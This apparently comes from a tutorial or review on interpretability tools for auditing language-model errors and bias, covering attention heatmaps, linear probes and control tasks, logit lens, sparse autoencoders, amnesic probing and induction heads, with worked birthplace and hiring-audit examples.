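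Neither side tested today's language models. The models they tested had one attention layer, while Llama-2 7B has 1,024 attention heads. Each head adds its output to a residual stream, which also carries information past the head. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were weak because the network had already mixed information from different words before the attention layer. When they used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers mix information between words in every layer, so the problem is probably at least as serious for them.

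*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why one would use attention to find the important input words when saliency methods exist for that purpose. This seems right for an auditor, since deleting a word or using an attribution method like that of Tan and colleagues is a more direct way to find which words matter. Attention heatmaps may not help the people who read the audit either. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention does correlate with importance, and their experiments with human subjects still led them to reject attention as a way to increase trust in a model.

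### What one head does across many texts

A head may also do other things on text the auditor never looks at. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for viewing a head's attention across many texts, and applies it to heads in the company's Claude Haiku 3.5.

One of these heads was already known to help the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also has two unrelated behaviours. It connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's internal activations, so they are distinct.

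Luger and colleagues also varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only when the year is between 1000 and 1986. They don't explain the cut-off, and nothing in the attention patterns had suggested it. It could easily mislead an auditor studying wrong birth years. If the model also knew less about younger people, low attention in this head would coincide with errors for people born after 1986, even if the head did not contribute to those errors.

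Another head was thought to select answers to multiple-choice questions. But none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and Luger and colleagues now think it helps the model repeat relevant material from the context more generally. An auditor can make the same kind of mistake by naming a head after its behaviour on her own prompts.

The head that was hardest to interpret attended mainly between places and people. In a list of countries described as European, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only one outside Europe. Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. Without these controlled sentences, someone might have assumed that strong attention meant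 the two words belonged together.

The same head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had already mentioned a Zambian charity. A head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to the charity's name and written features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a". The later head responded partly to those features. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. These results fit a head that responds to a mismatch between countries, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 suggests that something else about "Ivory Coast" contributed.

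The words on a heatmap therefore label positions and don't show what the residual stream contains at those positions. In the hiring audit, information about race could travel from the name of a college to the comma after it, and from there to the decision. The heatmap for the last step would show a head attending to a comma.

### Questions that attention inspection suits

Attention weights are good evidence of which positions a head did not take information from. If a head gives the politician's surname almost no weight, it moved very little information directly from that position, unless the value vector there is unusually long. Information about the surname may still have reached the head from another position, as happened with the Zambian charity.

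Attention weights can also help an auditor choose which heads to investigate. Suppose the model answers "Turin" to one wording of the birthplace question and "Milan" to another. She can list the heads whose attention to the surname differs most between the two wordings, after checking whether a change in the attention sink explains the difference. If she suspects copying, she can look for heads with high induction scores.

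A head can affect the model's decision even when its attention patterns are identical on two inputs. In the hiring audit, a head might give a weight of 0.3 to the candidate's name on both CVs. It then moves $0.3\,v_A$ from one name and $0.3\,v_B$ from the other, and the difference between those vectors may change the decision from "Yes" to "No". The auditor needs activation patching to find out whether the head contributes to that change.

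## What follows when a probe can read information from activations?

A probe may detect what attention patterns don't show, such as a difference in the information that a head carries from two candidates' names. If a probe can predict gender from the activations, they contain information about gender, but the rest of the network may not use it.

### Training a probe

An auditor who wants to know whether activations distinguish right birthplaces from wrong ones first needs labels. She asks the model where 1,000 people were born and marks each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Longer answers are harder to label. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet label every name, date and citation in a model's answers by searching the web. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels in 84% of 50 cases.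 When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

She then picks a layer and a token position. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on the position. When Mistral 7B answered trivia questions, a probe for errors had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the reply, but 0.85 at the end of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the AUROC was 0.76.

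The usual probe is a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, and training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$ so that $p$ is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. With invented values $h = (1, 0.5)$, $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum is 1 and the probe gives a 73% chance that the answer is wrong. In effect, the probe measures how far an activation lies along one direction, $w$, so it suits properties that the network represents as directions. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks represent high-level concepts this way.

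An activation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 entries. With only 1,000 training examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its score on held-out examples is informative. All questions about one person have to be in the same set, either training or held-out. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies the same rule to contrast pairs. The auditor also needs a separate set for choosing the layer, because picking the best of 32 layers by test score will make that layer look better than it is.

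### Control tasks

A probe can do well on held-out examples by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same probes on these control labels. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

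| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more flexible probe was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

In an invented example from the hiring audit, the auditor has 40 first names, each on 50 CVs, and splits the CVs at random into training and test sets. Her probe predicts gender with 96% accuracy. She then retrains the probe on labels assigned to each name by coin flip, and it scores 90%. The selectivity is only 6 points, so the probe could be getting most of its accuracy by recognising names it has already seen. She therefore trains on 30 names and tests on the other ten. Accuracy on gender is 92%, while accuracy on the coin-flip labels averages 50% over many rounds of flips, since nothing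 could predict a random label for an unseen name. The selectivity is now 42 points, so the activations must share something across names of the same gender.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that looked unselective because it scored 74% on a control task, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which penalises complicated probes.

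An auditor can also design a control to test whether a probe relies on a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. Copying works more often from early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the birthplace audit, the likely shortcut is fame, so the auditor can shuffle the "right" and "wrong" labels among people who are about equally well known.

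### What a probe has to beat

The text alone may reveal the label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets used to test hallucination detectors, four of which put a right answer and a wrong one in the same prompt. On one, HaluEval, a score computed only from the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98, so a probe with the same AUROC would prove nothing about the model's internals. In the hiring audit, the equivalent check is a classifier that uses only the spelling of the names, because many women's names end in "a".

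The model's own confidence is another cheap predictor. Obeso and colleagues compared linear probes with several measures of it, such as how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. These are the AUROCs for two Llama models:

| Test | Best confidence measure, 8B | Linear probe, 8B | Best confidence measure, 70B | Linear probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
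| Long medical answers | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The probes did clearly better than confidence on long answers. In the smaller model, confidence did slightly better than the probe on short trivia questions, which are the closest to asking for a birthplace.

The auditor should also compare her learned direction with random ones. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained 22 probes, each using only the activations' projection onto one random direction. If such probes also separate right answers from wrong ones, the two groups differ along so many directions that the learned one isn't special.

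### Logit lens and sparse autoencoder features

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's unembedding matrix to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$z^{l} = h_n^{l} W_U$$

The auditor can then follow the logit difference between "Turin" and "Milan" from layer to layer. If it were +2 at layer 20 and −2 at the final layer, the later layers would have turned a higher logit for Turin, the right answer, into a higher logit for Milan. This reading assumes that layer 20 represents cities along the same directions as the final layer. If it doesn't, the lens may show unrelated tokens even though the activations contain the answer in another form. The tuned lens addresses this problem by adding a learned transformation for each layer, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) explains.

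A sparse autoencoder instead approximates the activation as a sum of its features:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength. Training the autoencoder needs no labelled examples, but the auditor relies on the feature's verbal label being right and on the autoencoder having learned the feature she needs. The autoencoder also fails to capture part of the activation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used one with 16,384 features on Gemma 2 9B, and its normalised squared error was 0.21. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* cites a 2025 evaluation in which such features didn't consistently beat simple linear methods at probing tasks. An auditor who has labelled examples and a specific failure to look for has little reason to start with autoencoder features.

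Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared these methods by increasing a feature and checking whether the model's text changed to match. They found that the logit lens generally worked best in four small models, and attributed the other methods' weaker results to wrongly labelled autoencoder features and spurious correlations learned by the probes. However, the ten topics tested were words or names such as "coffee" and "San Francisco", which suit the logit lens because its features are tokens, so the result may not carry over to an attribute like gender.

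### Do models know the answers they get wrong?

Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect errors on ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. For some types of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points over the model's usual answer. They concluded that a model can encode which answer is right and still produce a wrong one.

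They also tried to predict the type of error from the activations. They could easily identify questions to which the model gave many different answers (AUROCs of 0.84–0.90), but had much more difficulty identifying those where it kept repeating one wrong answer (0.59–0.67). The complaint about the politician is more like the repeated answers. Cheang and colleagues had similar difficulty with errors based on a strong association.

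Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested the idea of hidden knowledge more directly. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they paired every right answer with every wrong one, and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

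One study compared a linear probe with three scores based on the model's outputs. The best of these scores was the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The probe ranked answers better than this score in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave a probability of 0.76 to "BMW", which makes an engine also called the B58. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer. On 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model gave it a probability below 1% and never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

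The probe had labelled training examples and the output scores did not, which may account for part of the gap. More importantly for an audit, the activations come from a run in which the model processes the question together with a proposed answer, so they show that the model can recognise "Turin" when somebody supplies it. Calderon and colleagues found much the same from models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Neither result shows that "Turin" was present in the activations while the model was writing "Milan". Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples also raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

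A probe may detect errors without relying on anything specific to the model that made them. Obeso and colleagues ran their detectors on text that other models had written, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower than on text from the detector's own model. (These detectors included small trained additions to the model's weights, so they no longer examined the original model.) *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise detects hallucinations from the activations of a model that only reads the text. An auditor can test for this by training a second probe on a different model that reads the same answers. If the second probe works equally well, the signal probably reflects how plausible the answers look to any model, and is little help in explaining why the first model got them wrong.

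The probes are useful for flagging invented items but far from reliable. On long factual answers from the 70B model, the linear probe caught 65% of invented items and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 100 out of 1,000 items were invented, the probe would catch 65 of them and raise 90 false alarms.

### Changing the dataset

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most probes scored above chance, but they rarely did better than the model's confidence in its answer, which needs no training. Probes transferred better between similar tasks, such as different sets of factual questions. Obeso and colleagues found that, on long answers, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples.

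Later studies disagree about how well these probes generalize. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks learned dissimilar directions, and that combining several probes didn't make them transfer reliably. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by contrast, reports that probes trained on simple statements transferred well to logical combinations and short questions, though only in more capable models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer within a subject got much worse once a task needed a few extra steps.

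*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may explain some of the disagreement. Its probes transferred among five types of truth but did poorly when the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a probe that had learned to detect expected statements would fail. Probes may also detect familiar wording, since *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that internal signals of truthfulness depended on how closely a statement resembled training text.

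Results can also conflict on a single dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on RAGTruth, which contains answers based on supplied documents, and all had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57. *Grounding Probes* reports 0.859 for its probe on the same benchmark, averaged across task types. The near-chance scores therefore probably reflect the set-up more than any limit of probing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 examples and averaged the activations over each whole answer, which could obscure a single false detail. Two of their trained probes reached 0.91 on another dataset, HaluBench.

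An auditor who trains a probe on athletes' birthplaces can't assume it works for politicians. She should test it on the people and wordings that appear in the complaints.

### From "decodable" to "used"

A probe can read information that no later layer uses, such as the invented signal for obscure people. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* gives an example from Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images. A probe given the full activations was about equally accurate at every layer, so its accuracy did not show where to intervene. Changing the activations along the direction under study had by far its clearest effect at layer 5.

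Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the information and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. They train a linear probe and delete the part of each activation that lies along its direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

With $w = (1, 0)$, the activation $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. The same information may remain along other directions, so researchers train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat the process until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the model from the final edited activations.

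They tried this on BERT's final activations, just before it predicts words. BERT's accuracy started at about 94% because the words it had to predict were visible in the input. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
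| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues removed each of six properties from BERT's activations and found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal. Phrase endings were easy to decode, but BERT predicted words just as well without them. Removing part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points. Joshi and colleagues describe the study as showing that BERT hardly needs part-of-speech information, but these figures support such a conclusion only for phrase endings.

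Even for phrase endings, the result applies only to what happens after the edited layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in the network. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about phrase endings lowered its score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

Removal can also damage more than intended. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so deleting 738 directions for grammatical relations left little information of any kind, and deleting random directions did nearly as much harm. Elazar and colleagues checked for this damage by giving the model the correct labels back and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the edit had destroyed other information too. The method can also leave some of the targeted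 information in place, because it removes only what a linear probe can find.

Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and identified the autoencoder features that contributed most to the direction of a probe for truth. Only about 12% of these were also among the features to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Removing features in both groups changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

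The researchers selected the shared features partly for their influence on the output, so the features' larger effect is unsurprising. The gap also narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The more useful finding for an auditor is that a probe's largest components may have little effect on the model's answer. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed from "False" to "True".

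### Gender in a model with no measured bias

Suppose a hiring model recommends CVs under women's names as often as under men's. An auditor trains a probe at the last token of the prompt, where the model outputs "Yes" or "No", and the probe predicts gender with 95% accuracy on unseen names. Some attention head must therefore have carried gender-related information from the name to the end of the prompt. But the model might use this information to write "her experience" in the next sentence, and the recommendation may not depend on it.

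To test this, she removes the gender direction and measures the change in each CV's logit difference between "Yes" and "No". If the scores barely change, or change no more than when she removes a random direction, she has no evidence that the decision uses gender. If the scores move up or down by 0.4 but the changes average zero, gender may be helping women who apply for nursing jobs and hurting those who apply for engineering jobs. Name swaps would also reveal that pattern, but removing the direction helps her check whether it comes from gender or from something else about the names.

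An auditor who removes a probe's "gender" direction from the activations may remove other information too. If more of the women than the men in the probe's training data are nurses, the direction will partly represent nursing, and removing it will hide a relevant qualification. She can avoid this by training the probe on pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. She also has to remove the direction at every position from the name onwards and in all later layers, because otherwise a later attention head could copy the candidate's gender from the name again.

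If the scores still don't change, that result holds only for the prompts she tested, so she should repeat the name swaps whenever the employer rewrites the prompt.

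## Is the model copying from its prompt?

Some wrong answers come from the prompt. If a user pastes in an article that wrongly says the politician was born in Milan, the model may repeat the city even though it has stored the right one. If an employer's prompt includes biased hiring decisions, the model may apply the same bias to new candidates. Induction heads are a well-studied mechanism for this kind of copying, and an auditor can look for them with a simple test.

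### Two heads and a short sequence

Suppose the text so far is "Mr Dursley frowned. Mr D", with the name again split into "D", "urs" and "ley". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers work together to complete the name:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" at the position of "urs" attends to the "D" before it. It adds to the residual stream at "urs" the information that the preceding token was "D".
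2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "D" looks for positions that carry this information. It attends to "urs" and copies it, which raises the logit of "urs" as the next token.

A single head couldn't do this, because it computes each attention weight from the residual stream at two positions, the current one and the one it might attend to. The stream at "urs" contains no information about the preceding token until the earlier head writes it there.

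The rule works for any tokens, including those in a false statement. If the prompt falsely says someone "was born in Milan", the same two heads can raise the logit of "Milan" the next time "born in" appears. Many induction heads match several preceding tokens instead of one, which helps when the last token is as common as "in".

### The induction score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). They use random tokens because a head reading ordinary text might attend to a word only because it is a plausible next word.

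The induction score measures the matching. For a sequence of $n$ random tokens repeated once, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives it as

$$I = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n-1} \alpha_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

The score is the head's average attention from a position in the second copy to the position $n-1$ earlier. With $n = 50$, position 60 holds the same token as position 10, so the head should attend to position 11, 49 positions back. Suppose a head gives the correct position a weight of 0.8 in 40 of the 49 cases and 0.1 in the other nine. Its score is (40 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.1) / 49, or 0.67. From position $i$, a head that spread its attention evenly would give each position a weight of $1/i$, which averages about 0.014 over the same cases.

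Researchers use different score thresholds to decide which heads count as induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head that scores above 0.3, and finds 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. The paper's own models, which have a separate component for copying, contain only four such heads when the random sequence is 128 tokens long, yet they copy better. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how readily a model copies.

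*Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for the Penzai software library, demonstrates this search. It used a repeated sequence of 20 random digits, because random tokens from the whole vocabulary tend to confuse the model, and ranked the heads by their average attention to the digit 19 positions back. About six heads attended clearly to the right digit. The tutorial then forced the ten highest-scoring heads to attend to the start-of-text marker instead, which made the model much worse at continuing the repeated digits.

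The same change had some effect on a repeated list of random words, but very little on ordinary sentences that contained a repetition, such as one about the fall of a palace gate. The model seems to use other mechanisms for those sentences. The tutorial is exploratory and covers only a few examples, but its results suggest that the heads an auditor finds with random digits may play little part in copying a false sentence from a pasted article.

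### What the score leaves out

The score measures only attention, so it doesn't show whether the head copies what it attends to. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for the training examples that give rise to induction heads, and it found those examples better with a measure of both matching and copying than with a measure of matching alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) instead prefers matching scores for identifying induction heads. It cites a 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues suggesting that nearly all heads can copy to some degree, so a copying score would not cleanly separate induction heads from the rest.

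An auditor can use the score to list candidate heads, then check whether each one copies on the failing prompt. She takes the vector that the head moves from "Milan" in the pasted article and calculates its direct effect on the Turin-minus-Milan logit difference. If the head copies the false city, this effect should be clearly negative.

In HeadVis, Luger and colleagues use a different version of the score, which averages a head's attention over cases of literal repetition in ordinary text. This text resembles what users write, but a head can also score well on it for reasons other than induction. They found that induction heads in early layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely.

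One of these heads responded to rhyme. At the end of "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", an earlier word with the same vowel sound, and made another line break more likely. Other heads matched words with their translations or opposites, the first item of one list with the first item of another, or "aunt" with "uncle". Luger and colleagues found that the rhyming head was loose only in how it matched tokens, and that once it had attended to a token, it copied that token just as a literal induction head would.

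The induction score misses such heads because it counts only exact repetitions of a token. In the birthplace audit, the article might say that the politician "comes from Milan" while the user asks where she was "born". A head could connect the two phrases and copy the city despite a low score. So the auditor should also list the heads that attend strongly to "Milan" on the failing prompt, whatever their score on random tokens.

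A high-scoring head may also be inactive on the prompt in question. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studies when Llama-2-7B repeats an item in a list like the one in the paper's title. Heads that earlier work identified as important for induction attended strongly to the repeated item in sentences designed to elicit repetition, but not in control sentences.

### Which failures could come from copying?

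Four kinds of complaint make this tool relevant. In each case the auditor can first edit the prompt and see whether the output follows:

| Failure | What the model might copy | Edit to try |
|---|---|---|
| Errors after wrong worked examples | The answers in the examples | Correct the answers |
| Repeating a false statement | "Milan" in the pasted article | Change "Milan" to "Naples" |
| Carrying over a label or stereotype | "No" after each woman's CV among the examples | Swap the labels between men and women |
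| Getting stuck in a loop | Its own earlier sentences | Delete the first repeated sentence |

If the model's answer changes from "Milan" to "Naples", the model is getting the city from the article, and the auditor can then investigate which attention heads carry it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably isn't copying. When the model gets stuck repeating text, attention heads may be only part of the explanation, since *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* also describes research that traces repetitive text to individual neurons.

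The induction score is irrelevant if the error doesn't appear in the text the model reads. For example, if that text is only a question about where the politician was born, no head can have copied "Milan" from it. But the auditor has to check all of the text, including hidden instructions from the developer, retrieved documents and the model's own earlier replies. Once the model has written "Milan" in one reply, it may copy the city into the next, so she should measure the first occurrence of the error.

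### Wrong examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied how wrongly labelled examples in a prompt affect a model's answers. They gave 11 models, all now several generations old, text classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. In the misleading prompts they shifted the labels consistently, so that every positive sentence might be labelled "negative". With 40 examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 37% accurate with the wrong labels and 66% accurate with the right ones. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the label that the examples implied, so it was following them rather than just getting confused.

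The logit lens reads a model's answer after each layer. In GPT-J, it showed that prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong examples led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13, after which the two diverged. Removing every layer after the 16th raised accuracy on the prompts with wrong examples to 48%. Removing only the attention heads in those layers had the same effect, while removing only the MLPs gave 38%. In the larger GPT-NeoX, none of these changes moved average accuracy by more than about one point.

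Halawi and colleagues then looked for "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input and make those labels more likely. In a toy task, the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the model reaches "beet", such a head attends to "sport" after the other vegetables. They scored each head by

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} \alpha(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{\text{other classes}} \alpha(x, y_i)$$

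where $x$ is the new input, $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $K$ is the number of possible labels. With three labels, a head that gives a total weight of 0.6 to the labels after vegetables and 0.2 to the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5.

"Overthinking the Truth" zeroed the outputs of the five GPT-J attention heads that scored highest on the toy task. This closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect example labels on 14 other datasets, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap and sometimes widened it. In the toy task, the five heads also directly raised the wrong label's logit relative to the right one's by 6.5 on average, compared with about zero for random heads.

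This is good causal evidence, particularly because Halawi and colleagues chose the heads on one task and tested them on others. But removing the heads left over 60% of the gap, and it closed just 15% when only half of the examples had wrong labels. Halawi and colleagues also acknowledge that setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later layers that depend on its usual output.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies two more groups of heads that help process false examples. It studies addition problems in which every answer is one too high, and finds heads that carry over the rule "add one", whereas an ordinary induction head carries over a token. Such heads also help the model solve a simple cipher and add in base 8, so removing them to prevent one failure could damage useful abilities.

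An auditor could adapt the score of Halawi and colleagues to the hiring case. If the employer's prompt includes past decisions, she can treat gender as the class and measure whether a head attends more to past decisions about candidates of the current applicant's gender. A high score would suggest that the head helps the model imitate past discrimination. She would have to vary occupation independently of gender, because a head that matches nurses with nurses could otherwise get a high score too.

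### The prompt against memory

When the prompt contains a false statement, the model's answer also depends on how strongly it has memorized the fact. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested models on prompts that state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the country's capital. The prompts covered every pairing of 248 countries and territories with a wrong capital. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, gave the false capital 26% of the time and the true one 43% of the time.

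The model was more likely to give the true capital when the country's name was common in its training text. It was also less likely to accept a false capital with a common name, such as Beijing. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on memory. A model should therefore be more likely to accept a false birthplace in an article about a minor politician than in one about a president.

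Yu and colleagues calculated each head's direct effect on the logit difference between the two capitals. They found "memory heads" that favour the true capital and "in-context heads" that favour the false one. When they multiplied the value vectors of one memory head by −0.7, the model gave the false capital in 86.2% of cases and the true one in 4%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution, which is a stronger intervention than removing it, so this result doesn't show that the head normally determines the answer.

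Changing the false answer to the true one would be more useful for an audit, but it proved much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of true capitals only from 43% to 50%, and weakening the in-context head did no better. Neither type of head controlled in general whether the model answered from its prompt or its memory. On CounterFact, a dataset that covers many kinds of fact, the same interventions made both true and false answers rarer and invalid ones more common. The memory head mostly promoted geographical words, which may explain why it helped only with capitals.

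### Copying a token or learning the task

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most "in-context learning", a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt. They had causal evidence for small models but only correlations for large ones. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task such as "give the country's capital". To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the example answers in prompts and replaced a head's output with its average from intact prompts. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

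Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples more than removing random heads did. But some of those heads were also function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

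The two studies partly measured different things. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger.

An auditor could easily mistake a function-vector head for an induction head, because function-vector heads also tend to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile. A head with a low induction score can still affect the model's answers. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found heads in GPT-J that strongly affected the answers on prompts with worked examples but showed no induction pattern on random tokens. The most influential heads attended mainly to the example answers. Halawi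 and colleagues selected their false induction heads in the same model by a similar attention pattern, so some of them may be function-vector heads.

The distinction affects which heads the auditor should test. If the model repeats a sentence word for word or gets stuck in a loop, literal induction heads seem the likely cause. If incorrect worked examples have led the model to adopt the wrong rule, function-vector heads are at least as likely a cause as induction heads.

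### Testing the suspects

A high induction score suggests that a head may be causing the error, but the auditor has to ablate the head on the failing prompts to check. The effect may be tiny. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) removed up to 100 of the highest-scoring heads from each of four models and measured how much less likely the models became to repeat the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In 13 of 16 comparisons, the probability fell more than when random heads were removed, but the median difference was only 0.000035.

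Testing heads one at a time can also miss an effect, because other heads may compensate. In the Gemma tutorial, removing four heads together stopped the model from copying digits, but restoring any one of them brought the ability back, so each would have looked unimportant if tested alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses only the model's weights to group heads by how closely the directions they write to match the directions that later heads read from. One group in GPT-2 small contained all five known induction heads along with others, and removing the whole group eliminated 94.7% of the model's copying. Such groups could help an auditor decide which heads to remove together.

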